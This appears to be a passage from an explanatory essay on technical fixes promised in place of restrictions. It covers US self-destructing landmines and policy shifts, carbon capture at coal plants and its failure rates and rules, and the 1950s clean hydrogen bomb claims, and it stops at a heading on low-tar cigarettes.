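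The battery claim has held up better, though the tests were too small to support its full precision. If none of 67,000 mines was still live, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of mines staying live on a test range is below about one in 22,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 mines without a failure. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Pentagon officials put the chance of an anti-personnel mine staying active beyond its set period at 6 in a million. Testing that figure directly would take half a million mines, so it was probably calculated, unless the Pentagon had run much larger tests.

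A mine with a flat battery still contains its explosive. In one Gator test, an antitank mine that had not exploded when triggered activated when somebody picked it up and shook it. Former CMS staff told GAO about explosions more than a year after the war that they believed were Gator duds going off by themselves, perhaps because of the desert heat. Bomb disposal teams therefore treat these duds as dangerous. They wait 22 days, one and a half times the longest timer setting, and then normally blow them up from a distance.

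A self-destruct timer also protects nobody until it runs out. According to an Army report on the Gulf War, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without recording them, and American ground units later found themselves driving through the minefields. The services attributed no American casualties to American mines. Of the 177 casualties from mines and leftover ordnance, they traced 35 to Iraqi mines, but the records for the other 142 are too vague to rule out American mines.

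The National Research Council's *Alternative Technologies to Replace Antipersonnel Landmines* (2001) judged that self-destructing mines could largely remove the danger after a war if armies used them properly. But only NATO allies and a few other countries had copied them, because they were more complicated and expensive. Most mines in use worldwide had neither a timer nor a battery that ran out. The main gain was in the United States, whose stock of its two older anti-personnel types fell from over six million in 1990 to fewer than 1.2 million by 2002.

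### The search for a substitute

Clinton had announced in May 1996 that the United States would seek a worldwide ban, but would keep self-destructing mines everywhere until the ban took effect. In Korea, it would also keep mines that don't self-destruct, and it would keep both kinds there until the threat ended or alternatives became available. Perry had warned that without mines in Korea, thousands of soldiers and tens of thousands of civilians would die.

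Other soldiers thought that no substitute was necessary. Human Rights Watch and Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation's *In Its Own Words* (1997) quotes an open letter to Clinton from fifteen retired commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, and James Hollingsworth, who commanded American troops in Korea. They wrote that anti-personnel mines were "not essential" given the range of other weapons available. Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, had said that American mines killed more Americans than enemies. The two organisations were campaigning for a ban and chose their witnesses accordingly, but those witnesses had extensive military experience.

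Congress had already tried restricting mines first. A law Clinton signed in February 1996 would have banned American use of anti-personnel mines for a year starting in February 1999. The administration asked Congress to repeal it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, and the ban never took effect.

By then the administration had made its conditional pledge to join the Ottawa Convention by 2006. Its condition required alternatives both to anti-personnel mines and to "mixed antitank systems", such as the Gator, in which anti-personnel mines protect the antitank ones. A separate presidential directive barred the use of "pure" anti-personnel mines outside Korea after 2003, but it still allowed those in mixed systems.

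The government asked the National Research Council to find technologies or tactics that could, by 2006, provide advantages similar to those of mines. A substitute had to fall outside the treaty's ban, which covers any mine designed to explode when a person comes near or touches it, even one with a self-destruct timer. The treaty allows charges that a soldier sets off by remote control, so one obvious approach was to have a sensor alert a soldier, who would decide whether to set off the charge.

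Engineers built a weapon of this kind, the Spider. When someone touches one of its trip wires, it alerts a soldier at a control unit, who decides whether to fire small grenades at that person. Early plans included a switch that would have let the weapon fire without the soldier, making it a banned mine again, but the Army dropped it. The Spider reached troops in about 2009. It was a reasonable replacement for mines that soldiers lay by hand around a position, but an aircraft could not scatter it across a road deep in enemy territory.

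Another project, RADAM, combined the existing ADAM and RAAM mines in a single artillery shell. As part of a mixed system, the ADAM would have been exempt from the 2003 rule, but it would still have been an anti-personnel mine under the treaty. The Pentagon never fielded RADAM.

So the search found a substitute for one use of mines, about three years late, but none for the mixed systems. In July 2026 the Army was testing an autonomous version of the Volcano, which can cover 32 acres with up to 960 mines (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*).

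It was also hard to say what a "suitable" alternative would have to achieve. When GAO asked what the 117,634 mines had done to Iraqi forces in 1991, the services could not identify any casualties, damaged vehicles or delayed units. The mines may still have had an effect, since an enemy who avoids a minefield leaves little evidence. But without a measure of what the mines contributed, engineers had no agreed target, and the Pentagon could always judge a candidate inadequate.

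### Six American policies in 27 years

The Bush administration abandoned the pledge before its deadline, announcing in February 2004 that the United States would not join the treaty. It promised instead that after 2010 the United States would stop using mines that do not self-destruct. Since then, American policy has changed with almost every president.

| Year | President | Where US forces could use anti-personnel mines | Joining the Ottawa Convention |
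|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Korea only after 2003, except in mixed systems | By 2006, if alternatives were ready |
| 2004 | Bush | Anywhere, if self-destructing | Rejected |
| 2014 | Obama | Korea only | Eventual aim |
| 2020 | Trump | Anywhere, if self-destructing | Not mentioned |
| 2022 | Biden | Korea only | Eventual aim |
| 2025 | Trump | Anywhere, if self-destructing | Not mentioned |

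Obama's policy stopped the production and purchase of anti-personnel mines and ordered another study of alternatives, as Just Security reported at the time. The government said it was "diligently" looking for solutions that would ultimately let it join the Ottawa Treaty, which bans these mines. The Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (January 2020) cancelled Obama's policy and let regional commanders authorize the use of self-destructing mines. Biden restored the limits in 2022.

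In November 2024, Biden approved a shipment of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty. Defence secretary Lloyd Austin said Ukraine needed something to slow down Russian attacks (quoted in Mutalov, 2024, *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*). The administration called the shipment a "limited exception" to its policy (Arms Control Association, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

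The latest memorandum, issued on 2 December 2025 by the Department of War (2025), the Pentagon's new name, removed the geographic limits again. It ordered a new policy within 90 days and set interim rules until the secretary signed one. The interim rules still forbid the use of mines that do not self-destruct. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a back-up that deactivates it. But the department will now scrap only broken or unsafe mines, whereas the 2020 policy called for disposing of any older mines still in its inactive stockpiles.

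Both memoranda, issued 22 and 27 years after the pledge, say the armed forces "should explore" buying alternatives that would further reduce the risk to civilians. Both also justify keeping mines by pointing to self-destruct, which the 2025 memorandum says can "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks". Perry had presented self-destructing mines as a step towards giving up mines, but once they were in service they became an argument for keeping them, and there was less pressure to find a substitute.

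Four munitions experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) identified Gator antitank mines in March 2026 photographs from near Shiraz, Iran. The United States was the only party to the war known to have them. CBS News reported that US Central Command declined to comment. The Ottawa Convention does not ban antitank mines, so even a member country could have used these. The mines' timers have the same three settings as in 1991, according to The War Zone.

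### What the ban achieved without a substitute

The 122 countries that signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997 agreed to ban antipersonnel mines without waiting for either fix. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear mines. By 2026, 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines between them, and 32 members had cleared all their known minefields, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

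Casualties have fallen too, although the figures are hard to compare. The National Research Council cites a Red Cross estimate that mines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year around 1990, a figure that may include many victims of other leftover ordnance. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that the campaigners' annual count found at least 6,929 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 2025. The older number is a rough estimate and the newer one covers only recorded cases, so the true fall is probably smaller than it looks. The treaty didn't cause all of the fall either, because some of the wars that had produced the most victims ended.

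The treaty's effect on stockpiles is much clearer. Destroying a mine removes any need to estimate how reliably it would self-destruct in sand or snow. Many of the armies that gave up mines could not have afforded American self-destructing mines, so waiting for them to convert would have left the old mines in service.

The ban is weaker than it was ten years ago. The 2025 casualty total was the highest since 2020, and 84% of the victims were civilians. Myanmar had the most casualties for the third year running. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the total partly to new production and use. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the treaty because they want mines for defence against Russia, which never joined. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, and the treaty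 still has 162 members.

These withdrawals support the Pentagon's old argument that some armies would not feel safe giving up mines without a replacement. A cheap substitute might have kept the five countries in the treaty, although they were also reacting to a war in which Russia was using mines on a huge scale. Ukraine is still formally a member but says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, which the Landmine Monitor (2025) calls unlawful.

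## Did carbon capture make coal clean?

Most projects to capture carbon dioxide from coal plants never got beyond planning. Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means separating carbon dioxide from exhaust gas or fuel and keeping it underground. From about 2000, governments and coal companies presented it as a way to cut emissions while still burning coal. Two large coal units in North America have since run with CCS, Boundary Dam 3 in Saskatchewan from 2014 and Petra Nova in Texas from the end of 2016, but neither unit's owners built a second.

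### How capture works, and what it costs in energy

A coal station burns its fuel in air, so most of its exhaust is nitrogen. At Petra Nova, carbon dioxide made up about 11.5% of the exhaust, according to ITIF (2020), a Washington technology think tank. Both North American plants capture it after combustion:

1. Fans push the cooled exhaust up a tower, where it meets a solvent that binds carbon dioxide.
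2. Pumps move the solvent to a second vessel. Steam heats it there, and it releases nearly pure carbon dioxide.
3. The solvent goes back to the first tower, and compressors squeeze the gas until it is dense enough for a pipeline.
4. The operator injects it deep underground, into porous rock filled with brine or into an oil field.

Capture before combustion needs a different kind of power station. In a gasifier, the operator heats coal with steam and a little oxygen to turn it into hydrogen and carbon monoxide. More steam converts the carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and yields more hydrogen. The carbon dioxide is concentrated and under pressure, so it is easier to separate. The turbine then burns the hydrogen. The drawback is that the gasifier is a chemical reactor of a kind few utilities had ever run.

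GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, describes a third method, oxyfuel combustion. The plant burns coal in pure oxygen diluted with recycled carbon dioxide or water. This makes the exhaust mainly carbon dioxide and water vapour, and cooling removes the water. Making the oxygen takes a lot of electricity.

All three methods use energy the plant would otherwise sell. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2005 that capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide would raise fuel use per unit of electricity by 24% to 40% at a new conventional coal plant, and by 14% to 25% at one with a gasifier. Even excluding transport and storage, capture can double the investment a power plant needs and raise the cost of its electricity by 50% or more, according to the supplement to *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (2024).

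Burning more coal to run capture equipment also produces more carbon dioxide. Suppose a power station emits 100 tonnes an hour without capture and burns 30% more coal with it. It now produces 130 tonnes, captures 117 and releases 13. The owner can correctly report 117 tonnes stored, but emissions have fallen by only 87.

A plant's capture rate can also mislead because it is the share of carbon dioxide removed only from gas that passes through the capture unit. It leaves out gas that bypasses the unit and hours when the unit is out of service. The tonnes stored depend on the capture rate, the unit's availability (the share of time it is fit to run), and how much of the exhaust enters it. A unit with a 90% capture rate that runs for 70% of the station's operating hours, and treats a third of the exhaust while running, captures 21% of the station's carbon dioxide.

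### Clean coal, capture-ready plants and targets

"Clean coal" was originally an answer to acid rain. The American programme of that name dates from the 1980s and paid for equipment to remove sulphur and nitrogen oxides. The term later came to cover carbon dioxide. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush promised a mandatory limit on power stations' carbon dioxide, but he dropped it in March 2001. In a letter to four senators, he mainly blamed the risk of higher electricity prices, but also cited the "lack of commercially available technologies for removing and storing carbon dioxide". Two years later the administration announced FutureGen, a coal plant that would supply the missing technology. This was close to deferring the limit until capture worked, although Bush never offered to restore it then.

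Europe's record is more mixed. EU leaders agreed in March 2007 to aim for up to 12 plants demonstrating carbon capture by 2015. The EU already capped power stations' emissions through its trading system, so capture supplemented an existing restriction. But in October 2008 the European Parliament's environment committee voted for a second restriction, a limit of 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour on large new power stations from 2015. No ordinary coal plant could have met it without capture. Negotiators deferred this limit. They dropped it from the final directive, promised only to review the idea later, and set aside emission allowances to pay for demonstration plants instead.

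The same directive set a much weaker condition. Developers seeking a permit for a power station of 300 megawatts or more had to assess whether a storage site existed and whether adding a pipeline and capture equipment later would be feasible. If so, they had to leave space for the equipment, but they were exempt if the assessment found that capture would be uneconomic. Engineers call a plant with this space "capture-ready", but it captures no carbon dioxide until the equipment is installed, and the permit set no deadline for that.

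In Britain, the energy company E.ON proposed a capture-ready coal station at Kingsnorth in Kent. The government toughened its terms in 2009, announcing that any new coal station would have to capture carbon dioxide from at least 300 megawatts of its output from the start, and from the rest once the technology was proven. E.ON shelved Kingsnorth that October, blaming the recession. Nobody has built a coal station in Britain since, and the last remaining one closed in September 2024 without ever having full-scale capture.

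International bodies also set targets for carbon capture. In July 2008 the leaders of the G8 industrial countries backed the launch of 20 large demonstration projects by 2010. *Carbon capture and storage at the end of a lost decade* (Martin-Roberts et al., 2021) gives the number as 10. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published a roadmap calling for 100 projects by 2020. Neither body could restrict coal, and both promoted capture alongside carbon pricing, efficiency and renewable energy.

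Governments followed the targets with money, offering more than $8.5 billion to as many as 27 projects after the financial crisis, but they spent less than 30% of it, according to the IEA's *Carbon capture in 2021* (2021). Four projects were operating as a direct result, all at North American industrial plants where capture is cheaper, and none at a power station.

| Promise | Target | Outcome | Did it replace a restriction? |
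|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2003 | FutureGen, running by about 2012 | Never built | Largely: Bush had dropped the promised limit two years earlier |
| EU leaders, 2007 | Up to 12 power plants by 2015 | None | Partly: the cap stayed, but negotiators dropped a limit on new plants |
| G8, 2008 | 20 projects launched by 2010 | Four operating in 2021 from the funding offered | No |
| IEA, 2009 | 100 projects by 2020 | About 26 operating | No |
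| Britain, 2009 | Up to four coal demonstrations | None | No: new coal plants needed capture to get a permit |

### Four coal projects

| Project | Cost, promised and actual | Start, promised and actual | Capture, promised and actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureGen | About $1 billion; cancelled at an estimated $1.8 billion | About 2012; never | At least 90%; none |
| Kemper | About $2.4 billion; about $7.5 billion | May 2014; never in commercial service with capture | 65%; none in regular use |
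| Boundary Dam 3 | C$1.24 billion; about C$1.5 billion | Early 2014; October 2014 | 90%; 65% on average, 2014–21 |
| Petra Nova | About $1 billion; about $1 billion | End of 2016; end of 2016 | 90%; 92.4% of the gas treated |

FutureGen was a planned 275-megawatt plant that would gasify coal, store the carbon dioxide and produce hydrogen. The Department of Energy abandoned the design in January 2008, saying that the cost had nearly doubled. Congress's auditors found a year later that the department had compared a figure in 2004 dollars with one that included future inflation, and that the real increase was about 39%.

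The Department of Energy tried again with FutureGen 2.0, which would have refitted an old Illinois power station with oxyfuel combustion and piped about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to a storage site 30 miles away. By January 2015 the project had not secured its commercial financing and the deadline for spending its stimulus money was approaching, so the department ended its support. The federal government had spent $200 million on this second attempt.

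The Kemper plant in Mississippi got much further. Southern Company built gasifiers of its own design there to turn cheap local lignite, a soft brown coal, into gas. The turbines briefly ran on that gas, but the company kept finding faults and postponing the opening. In June 2017, with the plant three years behind schedule, it gave up on coal. Kemper now burns natural gas without capturing the carbon, and the company's shareholders absorbed losses of more than $6 billion.

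Boundary Dam 3 is an old coal unit that SaskPower, the provincially owned utility, retrofitted with carbon capture. The capture equipment was out of service so often that in its first full year it collected only about 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, out of a planned million. SaskPower had to pay penalties to the oil company that had contracted to buy the carbon dioxide. Decarbonisation Technology (2022), a trade magazine, lists problems with heat transfer and with the flow of exhaust gas and solvent. Performance improved later, and the 65% average includes the bad early years. In 2018 SaskPower decided against fitting capture to the two neighbouring units because natural gas was cheaper.

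Petra Nova, the successful project, opened on time and on budget, and removed a larger share of the carbon dioxide from the exhaust it treated than promised. It treated only part of the exhaust, equal to 240 megawatts of output, or a little over a third of one of the station's four coal units. Its owners reported capturing about 3.5 million tonnes in three years, against 4.2 million at the full design rate of 1.4 million a year. Outages account for the gap. A separate gas-fired unit supplied the steam and power for the capture process, and its own emissions were not captured.

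The owners sent the carbon dioxide 80 miles to an oil field to push more oil out of the ground. They switched the capture unit off in May 2020, after the oil price had collapsed. The station kept burning coal without it, because no law required capture. The trade journal Modern Power Systems reports that one of the two owners, NRG, later sold its half for $3.6 million, less than 1% of its original value. The other owner, JX Nippon, restarted the unit in September 2023.

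ITIF argued after the shutdown that Petra Nova was a success because the point of a first plant is to learn from it and publish the data. That is a fair judgment of the engineering, but cleaning up coal also requires operators to keep the equipment running when oil is cheap.

### Seven of eight federal coal projects were never built

The US Department of Energy selected eight coal projects for funding from 2009, counting the two halves of FutureGen 2.0 separately. GAO found that only one, Petra Nova, was built. Three companies withdrew, two of them before signing an agreement, and the department ended its agreements with the other four projects before construction started. Kemper is not among the eight because it had received its federal grant in an earlier round.

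The US Department of Energy spent $684 million on eight coal carbon capture projects, including $472 million on four that it terminated. That was almost $300 million more than it had planned to spend on defining and designing those four. Senior officials had told staff to keep supporting projects that were missing their milestones. The department had also chosen the coal projects in a hurry, to spend stimulus money, and negotiated terms in under three months when a year was more typical. It was more careful with industrial plants such as refineries, paying for initial design work on 13 projects before choosing three for full funding. Two of those three were built and were still running in October 2021.

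Officials and project managers told the auditors that the technical problems could be solved and that the projects ended mainly for financial reasons. Fracking had made natural gas cheap, so coal power was losing customers even without the added cost of capture. Companies had also expected Congress to put a price on carbon dioxide. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2009 that would have done so, but the Senate never voted on it. American Electric Power had planned to capture at least 90% of the carbon dioxide from a 235-megawatt exhaust stream in West Virginia, but withdrew because the investment made no sense without a law limiting emissions.

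People who have just lost a project have some reason to blame the market rather than their own engineering, and the auditors heard from people at only five of the nine coal and industrial projects that received money. But most of these projects stopped at the design stage, before the technology could fail, so they provide little evidence about how well capture works.

### What the 88% failure rate measures

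Several studies have counted failed projects worldwide, and people often quote their results as if they measured the same thing.

Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage*, state that more than 80% of proposed projects end in failure, but in their own American sample, developers built 20 of 39 projects. They had started with 51 and left out those with too little documentation, which probably excluded more of the projects that failed early. Worldwide, developers had planned to have 149 capture projects with storage running by 2020, but more than 100 of them, over two-thirds, were terminated or put on indefinite hold.

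Success depended heavily on the type of plant. Over 70% of the proposed projects at natural gas processing plants were in operation, whereas close to 90% of the capacity proposed for power stations was never built. In the American sample, cheap projects with proven equipment and a firm buyer for their carbon dioxide did best. Developers abandoned 13 of the 14 most expensive projects, and the other, Kemper, also ended up capturing nothing.

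Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) studied 263 carbon capture projects from 1995 to 2018, including pilots, and counted a project as failed if its developers had terminated it or put it on hold. Most had failed. Each extra million tonnes of annual capacity raised the risk of failure by nearly 50%. If that effect compounds, as it usually does in such models, a project designed to capture three million tonnes a year has more than twice the risk of one designed to capture one million. This is a problem for coal because a single large coal station can emit more than ten million tonnes a year.

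*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) reports that 88% of planned capacity never came into operation between 1972 and 2017, among commercial projects of at least 100,000 tonnes a year. For electricity the rate was over 90%. Because large projects fail more often, the failure rate is usually higher when measured by capacity than by number of projects. Suppose developers plan five projects of one million tonnes and one of five million, then cancel three of the small ones and the large one. They have cancelled two-thirds of the projects but 80% of the capacity.

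| Study | What it counted | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 8 US coal projects chosen for federal funding | Never built | 7 of 8 |
| Abdulla and colleagues, US | 39 well-documented projects of all types | Never built | 19 of 39 |
| Abdulla and colleagues, world | 149 projects due by 2020 | Terminated or on indefinite hold | More than 100 |
| Wang and colleagues | 263 projects, 1995–2018 | Terminated or on hold | Most |
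| Kazlou and colleagues | Planned capacity, 1972–2017 | Never came into operation | 88%; over 90% in electricity |

All these rates measure cancellation, so they don't count a plant as a failure if it opens and then captures less than three-quarters of what it promised, as Boundary Dam 3 did. A cancelled project is also not evidence that capture equipment breaks down. IEAGHG's *Review of Constructability and Operational Challenges faced by CCUS projects* (2020) lists three reasons for cancellation that are not engineering problems (poor long-term economics, changes in government funding and disputes over who bears the risk) and two that are (poor integration with the host plant and flawed design).

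Other young technologies also often have high cancellation rates. Kazlou and colleagues found a failure rate of over 90% for floating offshore wind power and 66% for newer kinds of solar plant, mainly those that concentrate sunlight to make heat. American nuclear plants, a more mature technology, failed at a rate of 45% between 1972 and 1982. Carbon capture therefore did about as badly as one might expect of an expensive new technology. The officials who planned for a dozen plants by 2015 seem to have expected it to do much better.

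### Would a firm limit have made capture work?

Supporters of capture reply that the technology works but that governments never gave anyone a reason to buy it. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group that favours capture, notes that inventors patented ways of separating carbon dioxide in the 1930s, and that industry now captures at least 160 million tonnes a year to make products such as fertiliser and fizzy drinks (CATF, 2024). Wang and colleagues found that government support had been too weak to offset the risks of building larger plants, and recommended a carbon price to create a market.

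The first half of this reply is right, but most of the evidence comes from projects where capture is easier than at a coal station. A company that processes natural gas has to remove carbon dioxide anyway before it can sell the gas, so the only extra costs are compression and storage. At a coal station, separation is an extra cost too, and the exhaust gas is dirty and low in carbon dioxide. Storage can also be difficult, even at a gas plant. Decarbonisation Technology reports that the Gorgon project in Australia aimed to store 80% of the carbon dioxide from its gas but stored 45% in the year to July 2021, partly because sand blocked the injection wells.

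Self-destructing landmines are of some use to the army that lays them, since its own troops may have to cross the minefield. Carbon capture, by contrast, only adds to a coal station owner's costs unless somebody buys the carbon dioxide or the law puts a price or a limit on emitting it. Deferring limits on emissions therefore removed the main reason to build capture equipment. American Electric Power's withdrawal is the clearest case. Boundary Dam 3 also supports this explanation, because SaskPower approved it in 2011 knowing that Canada was about to limit emissions from ageing coal units.

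A limit might still have produced very little capture. SaskPower faced the same limit when it turned down capture for the neighbouring units. Britain required capture at new coal stations, but none were built. The EU had a carbon price throughout, though it fell below €5 a tonne in 2013, far too low to pay for capture. The US Congress raised the tax credit for stored carbon dioxide to $50 a tonne in 2018 and $85 in 2022, but by 2025 no other large American coal unit had added capture. Kemper would have failed under any carbon price, because its gasifier did not run reliably.

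So a firm limit in the 2000s would probably have led to a few more capture plants and many more closures, with gas and later wind and solar power replacing the coal. Capture and closure would both have cut emissions, but they are very different outcomes for a coal company. This helps explain why a company might support research on capture and oppose a rule that required it.

### The American power plant rule and its repeal

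The United States eventually wrote carbon capture into law. Under the Clean Air Act, a limit on power station emissions must rest on a method of cutting them that has been "adequately demonstrated", so regulators cannot base a limit on capture if it is unproven. California's ban on new reactors, by contrast, blocks construction while a required technology remains unproven.

In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a standard for new coal plants based on capturing part of their carbon dioxide. The agency cited four projects as evidence: Boundary Dam 3, Kemper, the Summit plant in Texas, and Hydrogen Energy California. The Government Accountability Office later listed the last two as terminated, and three of the four never captured carbon dioxide commercially. The final standard of 2015 relied mainly on Boundary Dam 3. It was never really tested, because hardly anyone wanted to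 build a coal plant by then.

The 2024 rule went much further because it applied to existing plants. It required coal plants operating beyond 2038 to cut their emissions, starting in 2032, by as much as 90% carbon capture would achieve. New gas plants that run most of the time faced a similar standard. The rule set the restriction first and gave operators about eight years to build the equipment.

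The argument was then about whether the few existing plants were enough to show that large coal plants could capture 90% of their carbon dioxide. In a joint comment, CATF and the Natural Resources Defense Council (CATF and NRDC, 2025) argued that they were, because testing on a slipstream (a portion of a plant's exhaust) is routine and does not weaken the evidence, and because the history of scaling up showed that 90% was achievable. Petra Nova's results support them on the capture rate. But no coal station of several hundred megawatts had captured 90% from its whole exhaust for years, and the rule would have required many to do so at about the same time, using pipelines and storage sites that did not yet exist.

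In June 2025 the Trump administration proposed two ways to roll back greenhouse gas limits on power stations. EPA (2025) preferred to declare that power stations do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution, which would have ended all such limits on them. The alternative was to repeal mainly the standards for existing plants and those based on capture. On 14 September 2026 the agency repealed most of the 2024 rule, including those standards. EPA (2026) said it did so because the rule relied on technology "not available at the scale and pace required". Lutz and Lawrence (2026) reported in *EPA scraps Biden power plant GHG rules, moves to eliminate other standards* that the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, supported the repeal of the capture standards.

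This reasoning is somewhat circular. Capture was not available at scale partly because companies had cancelled their projects when there was no limit, and the shortage of working plants then became the reason for removing the limit. The agency has also proposed to repeal every remaining greenhouse gas standard for power stations. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) predicted immediate legal challenges.

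### Capture in 2026

Outside coal power, capture has been growing. The Global CCS Institute, which promotes the technology, counted 77 commercial projects in operation in October 2025, up from 50 a year earlier, and another 47 under construction (Anchondo, 2025, *CCS projects grow 54% globally but get ‘mixed signals’ in US*). The operating projects capture about 64 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to the news site DecarbonFuse. That is roughly 0.3% of the 21 billion tonnes that Kazlou and colleagues estimate for the industries where capture could be used.

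Developers seem to be cancelling less than before. Kazlou and colleagues calculated that if the projects announced by 2022 failed at the old rate of 88%, the world would have 70 million tonnes of capacity in 2030. It had nearly that much in 2025, although the two counts may not use the same definitions. The IEA reports that governments have earmarked over $50 billion for carbon capture in three years, about six times what they offered after the financial crisis. But developers in Europe still cancelled 5.4 million tonnes of proposed annual capacity in 2025, more than the 4.2 million they made final decisions to build, according to IEEFA, a research group critical of fossil fuel investment.

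Little of this growth is at coal stations. Apart from the two North American units, the main examples are in China, where a state-owned company started a unit at its Taizhou coal station in 2023 that can capture 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Coal power worldwide emits around ten billion tonnes a year, so capturing it all would take some 20,000 units of that size.

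## What became of clean bombs, low-tar cigarettes, plastics recycling and Do Not Track?

Physicists, tobacco companies, plastics makers and advertisers have also offered technical fixes while governments were considering restrictions. None of the four promises came fully true, and the reasons had little in common.

### Clean bombs

In the spring of 1957, governments negotiating disarmament in London discussed a proposal to suspend nuclear tests, which were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. On 25 May President Eisenhower endorsed a twelve-month suspension, after which the United States would resume testing if there was no agreement on inspections. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had fought the idea, according to Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. In April he argued that the country would lose a year of testing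 just as it was on the threshold of a relatively "clean" hydrogen bomb. At the May meeting, he could not convince the president that a pause would endanger the weapons laboratories or delay small clean bombs for air defence.

Strauss returned to the White House on 24 June with three physicists from the University of California, Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills. They declared that the United States now knew how to make a hydrogen bomb with 95% less fallout, according to the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *Test Ban* (1957). With more development, they said, the fallout would become "essentially negligible". They strongly implied that this would take another four or five years of tests.

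In a hydrogen bomb, a small fission bomb, which splits uranium or plutonium atoms, creates the heat and pressure for fusion, which joins hydrogen atoms. In many designs of the 1950s, neutrons from the fusion then split a casing of uranium, which added much of the power and most of the fallout. Designers could make the bomb cleaner by replacing that uranium with lead, though this reduced its power. But they still needed the small fission bomb, and the neutrons still made the surrounding air and soil radioactive.

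At a news conference on 26 June 1957, President Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to a history of the bomb's designers. A week later, in *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1957) told reporters that the physicists had put existing bombs at "96 percent clean", meaning they gave off 4% of the fallout of the original bomb. He offered to let any country bring instruments to a future test and check.

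That 96% was a proportion, so the amount of fallout still depended on the size of the bomb. Mike, the first full-scale American hydrogen device, had about 500 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A bomb that powerful, with only 4% of its energy from fission, would leave as much fission debris as 20 Hiroshima bombs.

The promise drew mixed reactions. The New York Times thought a 96% clean bomb would shift the balance of power towards the free world. The Washington Post called it great news but did not want it to prevent an agreement with the Soviet Union. Francis Perrin, head of France's atomic energy commission, found it shocking to call a weapon of mass destruction clean. The best reply came from a chapter of the Federation of American Scientists at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory. Its members accepted that, if the world was going to use nuclear bombs, somebody should keep testing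 cleaner ones. But they thought the real choice was between a world with nuclear war and a world without it, and that technical improvements to the bombs were insignificant by comparison.

It is hard to show that the clean bomb delayed a test ban. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, had heard the physicists' appeal and wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to change position. On 3 July Eisenhower said that the American offer still stood and that the political and psychological benefits of an agreement justified some scientific disadvantage. The London talks collapsed in September because the United States would suspend tests only if the Soviet Union also agreed to stop making nuclear material for weapons, while Moscow wanted the test ban by itself. Dulles had set out the American condition the day after the physicists' visit, as Papers Past's *U.S. Policy on Arms Cuts* records. The physicists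 did give opponents of a ban a humanitarian argument for more explosions, when previously such arguments had come from the ban's supporters.

In March 1958, a National Security Council working group chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States would not have usable designs for small clean weapons by the end of that year. Making a clean weapon lighter made it less clean. More tests would generally help, but neutrons from the explosion would still make the ground radioactive, which limited how clean a weapon could be. The group added that exploding an ordinary bomb high enough to keep the fireball off the ground was a simpler way to reduce fallout. Clean bombs were necessary only against targets that called for a ground burst, such as runways and entrenched troops. The members disagreed about the military value of small clean weapons.

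The same month, Eisenhower (1958), in *The President's News Conference*, invited the United Nations to send scientists to a large explosion in the Pacific with "drastically reduced" fallout. An early version of the announcement, the State Department's *Draft Presidential Statement*, had promised to show fifteen observers a bomb "better than 90% free" of fallout. The president cancelled the demonstration in July, so no outsider measured the result. The armed forces were not especially eager for clean weapons, and that summer the Atomic Energy Commission was discussing how to persuade the Pentagon to ask for more of them.

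Before the 1963 treaty, designers made large bombs much cleaner but never eliminated fallout. The United States had tested a bomb in 1956 that took about 95% of its energy from fusion, so the 1957 claim of 95% had a factual basis. The Soviet Union did slightly better in October 1961 with the largest bomb ever exploded. About 97% of its 50 megatons came from fusion, but the remaining 3% still equaled about 100 Hiroshima bombs.

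The laboratories did not get four or five uninterrupted years at first, as the physicists' supporters could fairly point out. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958, and the pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes the pressure on Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume testing sooner. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States carried out hundreds more underground over the next three decades, but they did not produce a fallout-free bomb.

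Supporters also proposed peaceful uses. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, wrote that clean explosions could bring water to deserts, open mines and dig deep harbours (Cutler, in *Memorandum for Eisenhower From Cutler*). The government tried this in a programme called Plowshare. Its best-known test, Sedan, dug a huge crater in Nevada in July 1962. About 70% of the energy came from fusion, but the explosion still sent radioactive dust over several states. Plowshare ended in the 1970s without digging a harbour or canal.

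### Filtered and low-tar cigarettes

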